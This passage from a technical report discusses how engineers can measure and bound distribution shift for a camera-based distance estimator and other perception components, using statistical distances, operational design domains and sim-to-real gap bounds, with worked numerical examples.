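1. Choose a representation, meaning the numbers that will stand for each frame. These can be a physical quantity, such as blur, or features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the frame.
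2. Choose a distance between distributions.
3. Estimate the distance from the two samples.
4. Add an allowance for sampling error to get an upper confidence limit.
5. Repeat the measurement on parts of the test data to get a baseline.

For a single physical quantity, the Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate. Sort both samples of n frames, pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and average the differences:

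W₁ = (1/n) · Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

Suppose blur ranges from 0 to 5 pixels and n = 10,000 frames from each dataset give a distance of 0.30 pixels. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured share of frames below every level of blur is within √(ln(2/β) / (2n)) of the true share. Multiplying this bound by the 5-pixel range limits the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. At β = 2.5% the limit is 0.074 pixels for each dataset, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the distance between the datasets' distributions is 0.45 pixels. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) builds intervals from the same inequality. In its simulations, bootstrap intervals missed the true distance too often when that distance was near zero.

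The baseline shows how large a distance is normal. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) drew 20 random batches of 5,000 images from their reference data and measured each batch's distance from the whole. They then divided each new hospital's distance from the reference data by the average batch distance. But the reference data pooled three hospitals, and every batch contained images from all three, so the baseline measures sampling error rather than how much hospitals usually differ. For the distance estimator, splitting the test data by drive or week would be better than splitting it by frame.

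Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors on clear daytime scenes from one dataset and tests them in bad weather from another, so the weather changes along with everything else that differs between them. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) isolates the effect of the camera set-up by simulating the same scenes with two set-ups. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) isolate weather and light by photographing the same car and dummy pedestrian on a real test track, in dry daylight and in artificial rain by day and night. When engineers have only ordinary datasets, a vision-language model can help them identify what changed. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch,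 Hauser and colleagues (2026) use such models to propose descriptions of how two sets of driving images differ.

### Distances between features

A single quantity such as blur misses most changes between datasets, so researchers usually compare features from a pretrained network. For lidar, *SG-LDM* (2025) uses three networks. One processes the scan as a range image, one divides space into voxels, and one combines voxels with individual points. Each network measures the distance between datasets on a different scale, so engineers have to use the same network for every comparison.

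The Wasserstein distance is harder to estimate for feature vectors than for a single quantity. In hundreds of dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, which inflates the estimate. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) removes much of this bias and gives approximate confidence intervals for an upper and a lower bound on the distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance, a popular shortcut, averages one-dimensional distances over random directions. It is much easier to estimate but also much smaller. If every vector in 512 dimensions moves by 1 unit in the same direction, the sliced distance is only about 0.035, so it can't replace the ordinary distance as a radius.

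The Fréchet distance compares only the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the features:

F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

This equals W₂² for two normal distributions and is at most W₂² for any others. It can be zero for distributions with very different failure rates, such as the estimator's normal error distribution (0.006%) and the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (6.25%).

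Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, which scores the similarity of two feature vectors. A common choice gives 1 for identical vectors and nearly 0 for distant ones:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the datasets differ, frames are more similar to others in their own dataset than to frames in the other one, and MMD² is positive. The result depends on the bandwidth σ, which sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. *AGuide* (2026), which compares features from vehicles and drones, sets σ to the median distance within a common pool of features and uses that value for all comparisons. Sampling error in MMD does not grow with the number of features. With 10,000 independent frames from each dataset and a fixed σ, adding 0.074 to the measured MMD gives a 95% upper limit on the true MMD.

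A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the datasets apart and measures its accuracy a on held-out frames, half from each dataset. Let A be the region of feature space that the classifier assigns to the old dataset. Then

a = ½ · (1 + P(A) − Q(A))

Total variation is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all regions A, so it is at least 2a − 1, where a is a classifier's balanced accuracy at telling the two datasets apart. The two are equal only for the best possible classifier, and we can't know whether a trained classifier is the best. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) derives sharper lower bounds from classifiers, but these still don't limit how large the distance could be.

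| Measure | Can it serve as a radius? |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Yes, with an upper confidence limit and a known relation between the features and the component's error |
| Fréchet | Only for a set defined by means and covariances, because it can understate the Wasserstein distance |
| MMD | Only for losses that vary smoothly with the features; a pass/fail loss does not |
| Classifier test | No, it gives a lower limit on total variation |

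The restriction on MMD follows from its definition. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over a class of functions that the kernel determines. With the kernel above, the class contains only smooth functions, so it excludes a pass/fail loss, which is not smooth. Engineers can still use MMD to detect that the distributions differ.

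### What a small distance leaves open

A test that finds no difference between two datasets does not show that the difference is small. Suppose the estimator always fails on 2% of frames at a new site because they are of a kind it cannot handle, which breaks its contract of a 1% failure rate. The total variation is then about 0.02, and the best possible classifier can tell the two datasets apart with an accuracy of only about 51%. With 2,000 held-out frames, a test at the 5% level requires an accuracy of about 51.8%, so it would miss this shift 77% of the time. Kernel tests can also miss shifts. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that they become less likely to detect a difference as the number of dimensions grows.

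An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the distance is at least some chosen value and rejecting this only if the data show that it is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* constructs such tests for MMD. Their rejection threshold can't come from the usual method of shuffling frames between the datasets, because shuffling simulates a distance of zero. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) makes this point about testing whether a distance is at most ε.

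A small distance between features also does not rule out changes that the features discard. A network trained to recognise cars in any weather may give almost the same features for sharp and blurred frames, even if blur makes the distance estimator inaccurate. Engineers can avoid this by taking the features from the estimator's last layer before the output. A change that does not affect these features cannot affect the estimate, but it can still change the true distance.

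Unlabelled frames, however many the engineers collect, therefore cannot reveal a change in the relation between input and correct output. After a change of focal length, for example, every measure above could be zero while the estimator fails. Detecting such failures requires frames with known correct distances.

### Whether larger distances mean worse performance

In driving data, larger distances tend to go with worse performance, but the relation is loose. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on residential streets, clear weather or daytime, and tested it in ten other conditions. For each video segment of about 200 frames, they used the Fréchet distance between lane features to predict the F1 score, which combines the share of lanes found with the share of detections that are correct. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.63,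 ranging from 0.33 in parking lots to 0.76 in fog. The average prediction error was 0.17, larger than the 0.14 drop in F1 from clear weather (0.61) to rain (0.47). In fog, F1 was 0.63, slightly higher than in clear weather.

The detector's average confidence, which is computed without a distance, predicted the score a little better, with an average error of 0.13. The best method, a network that combined image and lane features, had an average error of 0.12, which is still almost as large as the whole effect of rain.

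Results for different places are similar. *OT on the Map* (2026) measures optimal-transport distances between regions and compares them with the accuracy a classifier loses when it moves from one region to another. The best rank correlations on two datasets, neither from driving, were about 0.54 and 0.65 in absolute value. Geographic distance is a poor substitute for measuring the shift directly. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between visual and geographic distance across street images from 25 cities.

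For lidar, the effect of switching sensors depends on the direction of the switch. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) trained detectors on a high-resolution and a low-resolution sensor. The detector trained on high-resolution scans had 25% higher average precision on those than on low-resolution scans. The detector trained on low-resolution scans also did better on high-resolution scans, by 11%. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) similarly reports that detectors trained at low resolution do comparably well at high resolution, but not the reverse. A symmetric distance, such as Wasserstein, Fréchet or MMD, is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. According to *3DLabelProp* (2025), differences between sensors are far more pronounced for lidar than for cameras, which makes the problem more serious for lidar.

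A large distance between datasets can leave a classifier's performance unharmed. Guan and Zhou tested a tumour classifier at two new hospitals with different scanners. MMD and the Wasserstein distance were about 25 times the baseline at both. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the reference data's spread, was about 130 times the baseline at the first hospital and 270 times at the second. A separate classifier could also easily tell both hospitals' images from the reference data. Yet the tumour classifier's area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of tumour from normal images and 0.5 for guessing, fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second. Guan and Zhou report 20 batches per hospital, but these are repeated samples of only two shifts.

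A small distance between datasets can accompany a large loss in performance, as in traffic signal control. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a signal controller on simulated traffic based on counts from one morning hour at an intersection in Utah. They measured distance as the largest change in any traffic movement's share of vehicles. In simulations that separated this shift from the number of vehicles, increasing the distance by 0.02 raised travel time by 42% on average. Two afternoon hours had almost the same distance, 0.067 and 0.069, but average travel times of 315 and 635 seconds. The distance ignores the total number of vehicles, which also differed between the hours.

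Representing the data in more detail can make the measured shift a better predictor of performance. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, counted the five-minute intervals that differed substantially between two scenarios. In 20 simulated scenarios with the same number of vehicles, this count predicted travel time much better than a Kullback–Leibler divergence on hourly volumes did. The count was more strongly related to travel time for a learned controller than for a rule-based one.

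### Reweighting road-test data

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured shift in real road tests of one version of a self-driving system. Each scene showed another vehicle cutting in. A network summarised each scene as 64 numbers, and a classifier tried to use these summaries to tell two sets of scenes apart. Its accuracy was 53.3% for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week. The total variation distance between the distributions of summaries was therefore at least about 0.07 across weeks and 0.33 across regions, before allowing for sampling error. Other types of classifier gave different values, but the shift was always larger between regions than between weeks.

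The share of scenes with uncomfortable driving changed much less than the scenes themselves. Between weeks, it fell from 6.24% to 6.08%. A total variation ball of radius 0.068, the average classifier result for weeks, would allow it to rise from 6.24% to about 13%.

Lu and colleagues also used the first week to predict this share in two later weeks. They found regions of the 64-dimensional space where the mix of scenes had changed and reweighted the first week's scenes to match the later weeks. After reweighting, the predictions were off by 0.96% and 0.50% of the true values. The method assumes that every kind of scene in the later weeks also occurred in the first, and that scenes with the same summary are equally likely to be uncomfortable in both periods.

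These errors are too small relative to sampling error to show how accurate the method is. Even if a single week had contained all of the dataset's roughly 177,000 scenes, the measured share would have a standard error of about 0.9% of its value. In a second experiment, with about 90,000 scenes a day, reweighting reduced errors of 4.2% and 6.5% to 0.6% and 1.0%. But the standard error for each day is about 3%, so chance could also explain the original differences between the days.

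### Checking the radius in operation

A deployed system can repeat the measurement on a window of recent frames. If the upper confidence limit is below the assumed radius, the window supports the assumption. If the lower limit is above the radius, the assumption has failed. If the radius lies between the two limits, the result is inconclusive, and the engineers have to decide in advance what the system should do in that case, such as drive more slowly.

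Suppose the assumed radius is 0.2 pixels of blur on the 5-pixel scale. Even if the measured distance is zero, its 95% upper confidence limit falls below 0.2 pixels only after about 1,150 independent frames. If frames ten seconds apart count as independent, collecting them takes 3.2 hours of driving. If a blur of 0.4 pixels suddenly affected every frame, the measured distance would reach 0.2 pixels only after 1.6 hours, when blurred frames filled half the window. A shorter window would react faster, but more windows would be inconclusive.

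Small radii take much longer to check. The estimator's contract allows a total variation of 0.59 percentage points. To detect a shift of that size 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a test of classification accuracy needs about 310,000 held-out frames, half of them new, even with the best possible classifier. At one independent frame every ten seconds, collecting the new frames takes about 430 hours of driving. Pooling frames from a fleet reduces the time needed, but cars in the same storm do not provide independent evidence about the weather. Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 separate windows would produce five on average, unless the engineers make each test stricter.

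Engineers can use a check that takes hours to decide whether to withdraw or retest a component, but it is too slow to prevent a collision caused by the next wrong distance estimate. Monitors that judge single frames react faster. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses features from large pretrained vision networks to flag unusual inputs. However, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs.

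A drop in the component's own confidence is another possible warning sign. Confidence fell at the hospital where Guan and Zhou's classifier got worse and rose at the other hospital. But *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that estimating a radar detector's performance from its average confidence tends to overstate that performance under shift.

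An alarm threshold also needs testing against actual performance. Tonguz and Taschin suggest withdrawing their traffic controller when the distance reaches 0.04, where they expect travel time to have roughly doubled. In their data, the distance was only 0.032 for the hour from 9 to 10 am, but travel time had already tripled, from 74 to 221 seconds.

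## Bounding shift by specifying the operating conditions

Measured distances between distributions describe shifts that have already happened. A manufacturer can also limit future shifts by specifying the conditions in which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain. For a car that uses the distance estimator, the domain might be motorways at up to 100 km/h, by day or night, with at most light rain and no fog or snow.

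### Writing down the domain

In the standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) groups the possible conditions under three headings.

| Heading | Contents | Example for the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road type and surface, lanes, signs, junctions, roadworks | Motorways with marked lanes |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, connectivity | Day or night, at most light rain |
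| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | No pedestrians, at most 100 km/h |

Boundaries have to be objective, so "light rain" needs a definition such as "at most 2.5 mm per hour". ISO also defines a target operational domain (the conditions a system will meet where it is deployed) and a current operational domain (the conditions around it now). If the target domain includes conditions outside the design domain, the system needs a safe fallback for those conditions.

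ISO still lists the first edition of this standard as current. The latest edition of SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dates from April 2021. It defines the levels of automation and excludes automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only for a moment. ISO 34503 mainly addresses cars that drive themselves within limits, but engineers building an emergency brake can borrow its format. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally.

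Regulators have begun to require descriptions of operating conditions. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft, lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The list does not include how often each condition occurs. One part of the package, Regulation 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations of the draft on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

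The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on deriving a learned component's domain from assumptions about the whole system.

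Computers cannot easily check a domain written in ordinary language. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned the ISO 34503 headings into templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. One template restricts lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 m, and Pkl rejects any other value. They tested the format on an example domain for a car in Sweden but did not test a vehicle. A writer can omit any attribute that has a default value, so a reviewer has to check that the defaults suit the car. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical attributes explicitly. They also mention that Pkl could store probabilities but do not explore this.

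### Why a domain alone gives no useful bound

A domain limits which conditions can occur but not how often. Suppose that, of the estimator's 500 rainy test frames, it failed on 8 of the 400 with light rain (2%) and 8 of the 100 with moderate rain (8%). A winter of constant light rain would stay inside the domain, but the estimator would fail on 2% of frames and break its 1% contract. If the failure rate within light rain can also change, the domain gives no protection, because a distribution could put all its probability on one image that the estimator gets wrong.

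The same gap appears in the Wasserstein distance. If φ is the diameter of the domain, meaning the largest distance between any two permitted inputs, then

W₁(P, Q) ≤ φ

for all distributions P and Q on the domain, since no probability can move further than φ. The bound is trivial, because a ball of that radius contains every distribution on the domain. Take rainfall as the only input, with a limit of 2.5 mm per hour. If 4% of the test frames have rain, at 1 mm per hour on average, a winter of constant rain at the limit lies 2.46 mm per hour from the test data, which is almost the whole diameter. If at most 20% of frames can have rain, the largest possible distance falls to 0.46 mm per hour.

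Four steps turn a domain into a bound on the failure probability:

1. Set a range for how often each condition occurs, using traffic and weather records.
2. Test the component within each condition.
3. Limit how much the failure rate within a condition can change.
4. Restrict operation when a monitor detects that the system has left the domain.

The result is

b ≤ max Σ q_d · (u_d + s_d) + m

where q_d is the share of condition d, u_d is the upper confidence limit on its failure rate, s_d is an allowance for changes within the condition, and m is the largest share of frames that can fall outside the tested conditions while the system is still operating. The maximum runs over all permitted shares, as in the earlier worst-mixture calculation. The formula counts every frame in m as a failure.

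### Setting the frequency ranges

Weather records are in hours and the contract is in frames, so the engineers have to convert one into the other. They can weight each hour of rain by its traffic to find the share of distance driven in rain. Suppose this share ranged from 9% to 17% over the last 19 winters. If rain slows traffic by 10%, a car records more frames per kilometre in rain, and 17% of the distance becomes 18.5% of the frames. A limit of 20% leaves a small margin above this. By the earlier rule for past shifts, the next winter has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being wetter than all 19, if the climate is not changing.

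The range has to cover the same period as the contract. An annual average would hide a wet winter. A range for the whole fleet does not hold for each car, since a night-shift worker may drive almost entirely in the dark.

### Limiting variation within a condition

A domain also limits how much conditions can vary within a category such as rain, because it cuts off the worst part of the range. With moderate rain excluded, the worst mixture of 40% day, 40% night and 20% light rain has a failure rate of 0.60% at the measured rates, down from 0.84%. With 95% upper limits for each condition the total is 1.10%, which is still too high. Testing on 1,200 frames of light rain instead of 400, with the same failure rate, would bring it below 1%:

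| Item | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 40% × 0.18% | 0.07 |
| Night | 40% × 0.79% | 0.32 |
| Light rain | 20% × 2.80% | 0.56 |
| Left for changes within conditions and frames outside the domain | | 0.05 |
| Contract | | 1.00 |

The wider domain, which included moderate rain, needed 20,000 rainy frames and 6,000 night frames to reach 0.98%.

The remaining 0.05 points allow the failure rate in light rain to rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and that leaves nothing for m. If the failure rate rises steadily with rainfall, the engineers can test close to the limit of 2.5 mm per hour and use the failure rate measured there for all light rain. No increase in rainfall within the domain could then make the bound false, although larger drops or more spray from trucks still could.

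### Detecting an exit

ISO 34503 explicitly leaves out requirements for monitoring the domain, so engineers have to work out how good a monitor must be. Suppose the car leaves its domain once in every 20 hours of driving, and the monitor and the fallback together take 30 seconds. The car then spends 0.042% of its time outside the domain, which is just within the 0.05 points. If the monitor also misses one exit in 50, and each missed exit lasts half an hour, the share more than doubles to 0.092%.

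Testing outside the domain makes this term much smaller. With 8 failures in 100 frames of moderate rain, the upper limit on the failure rate there is 14%. If every exit leads into moderate rain, the engineers can multiply the 0.092% by 14%, which gives 0.013%. ISO also recommends tests outside the domain, though to prevent misuse.

A monitor can also estimate how well the component is working in the present conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on each other probabilistically, for the object detector in an automated valet parking system. The paper traces hazards, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. During operation, the network combines these measurements with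 the uncertainty in the model and its data to estimate the probability that the detector is working correctly, along with a variance for that probability. A car could slow down when the probability drops, even if no one knows in advance how often fog occurs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the evidence used to build the network.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used decision trees to refine the domain's boundaries from simulation runs. Their published rules show why a person has to review learned boundaries. For the same lighting and fog, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, and another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h in little or no rain, so the rules both exclude and permit a car at 60 km/h in dry weather. If the rules use the units in the paper's table, they also permit dense fog in heavy rain at such speeds but exclude the same rain in clearer air.

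### Combinations too rare to test

Separate limits on rain, light and speed permit every combination of the allowed values. Ten attributes with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 299 independent, failure-free frames per combination, or about 18 million in total. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual solution of dropping the most improbable situations once the risk from them is low enough. Dropping them relies on a claim about how often they occur, which also needs evidence.

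To get that evidence, the engineers can fix a list of well-tested combinations and then collect fresh frames. If 12 of 10,000 fresh frames fall outside the list, the 95% upper limit on the share of such frames is 0.19%, far above the 0.05 percentage points available. About 6,000 fresh frames with none outside the list would show a share below 0.05%. Either result holds only for the distribution the fresh frames came from, so the engineers also need a limit on how often frames outside the list occur in deployment.

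A domain can also follow the combinations that occur in recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a kernel around each recorded condition xᵢ. The kernel gives any other condition x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The total affinity is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded conditions contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to another condition's score, that score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out data to set this threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions. When a condition known to lie outside the domain scores above a fixed limit, the method shrinks the kernels that contribute most until the score falls below that limit. Christensen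 and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case.

Their method deliberately ignores how often each condition was recorded. It merges duplicates, so ten thousand recordings of the same dry road shape the domain no more than one does. It keeps the visit counts as evidence of coverage, and engineers could use them in the first step above. The threshold limits wrongful exclusions but not how often a component fails inside the domain.

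### Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor can detect

ISO concedes that no practical domain definition covers every attribute of the deployment environment. Suppose a new kind of tail light flickers too fast for people to see, and some camera frames show it switched off. The estimator in a car behind such a light could fail on a dry motorway by day, well inside the car's domain. Neither a monitor of listed attributes nor a kernel method would detect the problem, because nobody recorded the flicker. A restrictive definition, which permits only what it lists, would not help either, because it can exclude only values of attributes someone thought to include.

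Engineers can find some of these attributes by investigating failures whose listed conditions look harmless. Sidley reports that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. These investigations can reveal an attribute only after it has caused a problem, so they don't protect the first cars that encounter it. Any allowance in m for unlisted attributes is a judgement, because past records cannot bound the frequency of something that has not yet appeared.

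The car cannot measure some of the listed attributes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's table separates starlight from an overcast night at 0.0001 lux, a difference that the car's own headlights would mask. Black ice may look like a wet road. A smear on the camera lens may hide both the car ahead and the rain that should trigger the monitor. A separate rain sensor avoids that shared failure. For ice, the engineers could use a cautious substitute, such as treating every road below 3°C as icy. If no substitute exists, they should count the condition as part of the domain and give it a share and a failure rate, because an unenforceable limit does not restrict the deployment distribution.

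### Widening the domain later

Defenders of narrow domains reply that a manufacturer can start with motorways in light rain, collect evidence and add conditions one at a time. This is a good reply where the component already works in the new condition and only the data are missing. For the estimator, more data would help only up to a point. Even if unlimited test data confirmed the measured rates, moderate rain could make up at most 6.7% of frames before the worst mixture violated the contract. Allowing a larger share would require a better estimator.

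The evidence also has to come from outside the current domain. Even extensive driving in light rain does not reveal the failure rate in moderate rain. The manufacturer could run the estimator in moderate rain without letting it control the car, and compare its output with a laser scanner's measurements. Each decision to widen the domain carries a chance of error, so ten decisions need 99.5% confidence each to guarantee 95% confidence in all ten together.

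A narrow domain also means more exits. If excluding anything heavier than light rain makes the car leave its domain every 5 hours instead of every 20, m is four times as large. Even with no missed exits, the monitor and fallback would together have to take less than 9 seconds to stay within the 0.05 points.

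## Carrying guarantees from simulation to the real system

Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to test often enough on the road, so engineers simulate them. Suppose the manufacturer builds an emergency brake that relies on the distance estimator. The brake fails if the cars touch, and it must not fail in more than 0.1% of approaches to a stationary car. Showing this on a test track with 95% confidence takes 2,995 approaches without a failure. A simulator can run 100,000 approaches overnight, and if the brake fails in 20 of them, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.03%.

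That limit describes only the simulator, whose scenarios and physics now define the nominal distribution. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real tyres do, a million more simulated runs will contain the same error. To make a claim about the car, the engineers need real runs to measure how far it differs from the simulation.

### The paired-run bound

The engineers can give each real run a simulated twin with the same speed, distance, weather and road. When a real run fails, its twin either fails too or passes. The probability that both fail is at most the probability that a simulated run fails, so

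Pr(real run fails) ≤ Pr(simulated run fails) + Pr(real run fails and its twin passes)

This holds however bad the simulator is, provided that the pairs, the simulated runs and the runs in deployment have the same mix of scenarios. But estimating the added term requires real runs. If 300 pairs contain no case in which the real run fails and its simulated twin passes, the 95% upper limit on the added term is 0.99%. If all 300 real runs passed, the same limit would apply to the real system's failure rate without any simulator.

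The full bound is slightly worse, because each of its two limits must hold with 97.5% confidence for both to hold with 95%.

| Result of 300 real runs | Failures in 100,000 simulated runs | Limit from real runs alone | Paired-run bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 20 | 0.99% | 1.25% |
| 6 failures, all twins pass | 20 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 6 failures, all twins fail | 2,000 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Pairing helps only when failures are common and the simulator predicts them. For the brake's 0.1% target, the added term alone would require about 3,000 pairs.

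Even a perfect simulator can produce disagreements. If independent sensor noise makes a scenario fail 1% of the time both in simulation and on the real system, the real run fails while the simulated run passes in 0.99% of pairs. The bound is then almost twice the true failure probability.

Engineers can also assume a limit on the difference between simulation and the real system instead of measuring it. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use simulated runs to derive failure bounds that tolerate a specified amount of shift. This requires no real runs, but engineers have to justify the amount of shift they assume, as with any radius.

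### Requiring simulated runs to pass with a margin

A pass/fail comparison ignores how close each run came to failing. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead measure the distance between two systems' trajectories under the same input. For the brake, let the clearance be the smallest distance between the cars during a run. The earlier buffer argument, applied to whole runs with a margin of ε, then gives

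Pr(real run fails) ≤ Pr(simulated clearance ≤ ε) + Pr(clearances differ by more than ε)

Qin and colleagues prove the general version for any measure of safety that changes smoothly enough with the trajectory.

A margin alone does not reduce the number of real runs needed. Suppose the largest difference in 300 pairs is 0.4 m, and 150 of the 100,000 simulated runs have a clearance of 0.4 m or less. At 97.5% confidence each, at most 1.22% of runs have a larger difference and at most 0.18% of simulated runs have a clearance that small, which gives a total bound of 1.40%. This bound improves only if other evidence limits the difference. If the specifications of the brakes, tyres and camera guarantee a difference of at most 0.6 m, and 300 simulated runs have a clearance of 0.6 m or less, the bound is 0.33%.

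With margins, the engineers can also reuse the measured gap for a new controller if they measure how the vehicle responds to single commands instead of how whole runs end. The new controller must stay within the states and commands already tested.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between simulation and hardware on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots. They sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and compared its next state with a simple model's prediction. In 600 Robotarium samples, the largest difference was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of new samples would exceed that difference.

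Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to this size to the model and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs. Without further tuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 real runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. By themselves, these runs show only that the failure probabilities are below 7.2% and 26%, respectively.

The measured gap does not lower those figures much, because the 0.5% applies to one time step. Simulated runs could last 200 steps, and 200 × 0.5% is 100%, so adding up the steps gives no guarantee for a run. To get 1% per run this way, the engineers would need about 60,000 samples. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes this method of adding up the steps and a more efficient bound that treats the whole time series at once. The simulated disturbances were also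 independent from step to step, so they partly cancelled out, whereas a robot with a worn wheel drifts in the same direction at every step.

### Simulation-gap functions

A single number such as 0.198 has to cover the worst state and command. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate limit for each state x and command u:

|next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

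A controller designed to withstand a disturbance of size γ in the model should then also work in the simulator.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to lie above the measured difference at every point of a grid of states and commands. To cover the points in between, they add a Lipschitz term:

γ(x, u) = network(x, u) + L₁ · √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x · ε_x + L_u · ε_u

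Here ε_x and ε_u are the largest distances to the nearest grid point, L₁ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of the difference itself. For a wheeled robot that can drive sideways, the network's output was at most 0.11 m in one direction and 0.08 m in the other, but the Lipschitz term added about 0.20 m to each, so most of the gap comes from the grid spacing rather than the measured difference. Halving the spacing would halve the Lipschitz term but require 16 times as many grid points, because the grid covers two state variables and two commands.

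The method assumes that the same command in the same state always has the same result. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) drops this assumption. In its tests, a controller designed with the older gap function from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from one starting point in a simulator with random noise. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

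| | Sangeerth and Jagtap | Sangeerth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What γ limits | Difference in the next state | Difference in the average next state |
| Assumptions | Deterministic simulator, Lipschitz constants estimated from data | Limited variance and Lipschitz constants, both estimated from data |
| Systems | Sideways-driving robot, pendulum | TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot), pendulum |
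| Largest position gap per step | 0.31 m | 0.11 m |
| Largest commanded movement per step | 0.30 m | 0.01 m |
| Stated confidence | Certain if the Lipschitz constants are right | 95.95% for the robot, 93.8% for the pendulum |

Both papers used the robot simulators Gazebo and PyBullet in place of the real system, and a few equations as the "simulation." They leave real-world measurements to future work, so an engineer would still have to measure the gap between Gazebo and the actual robot.

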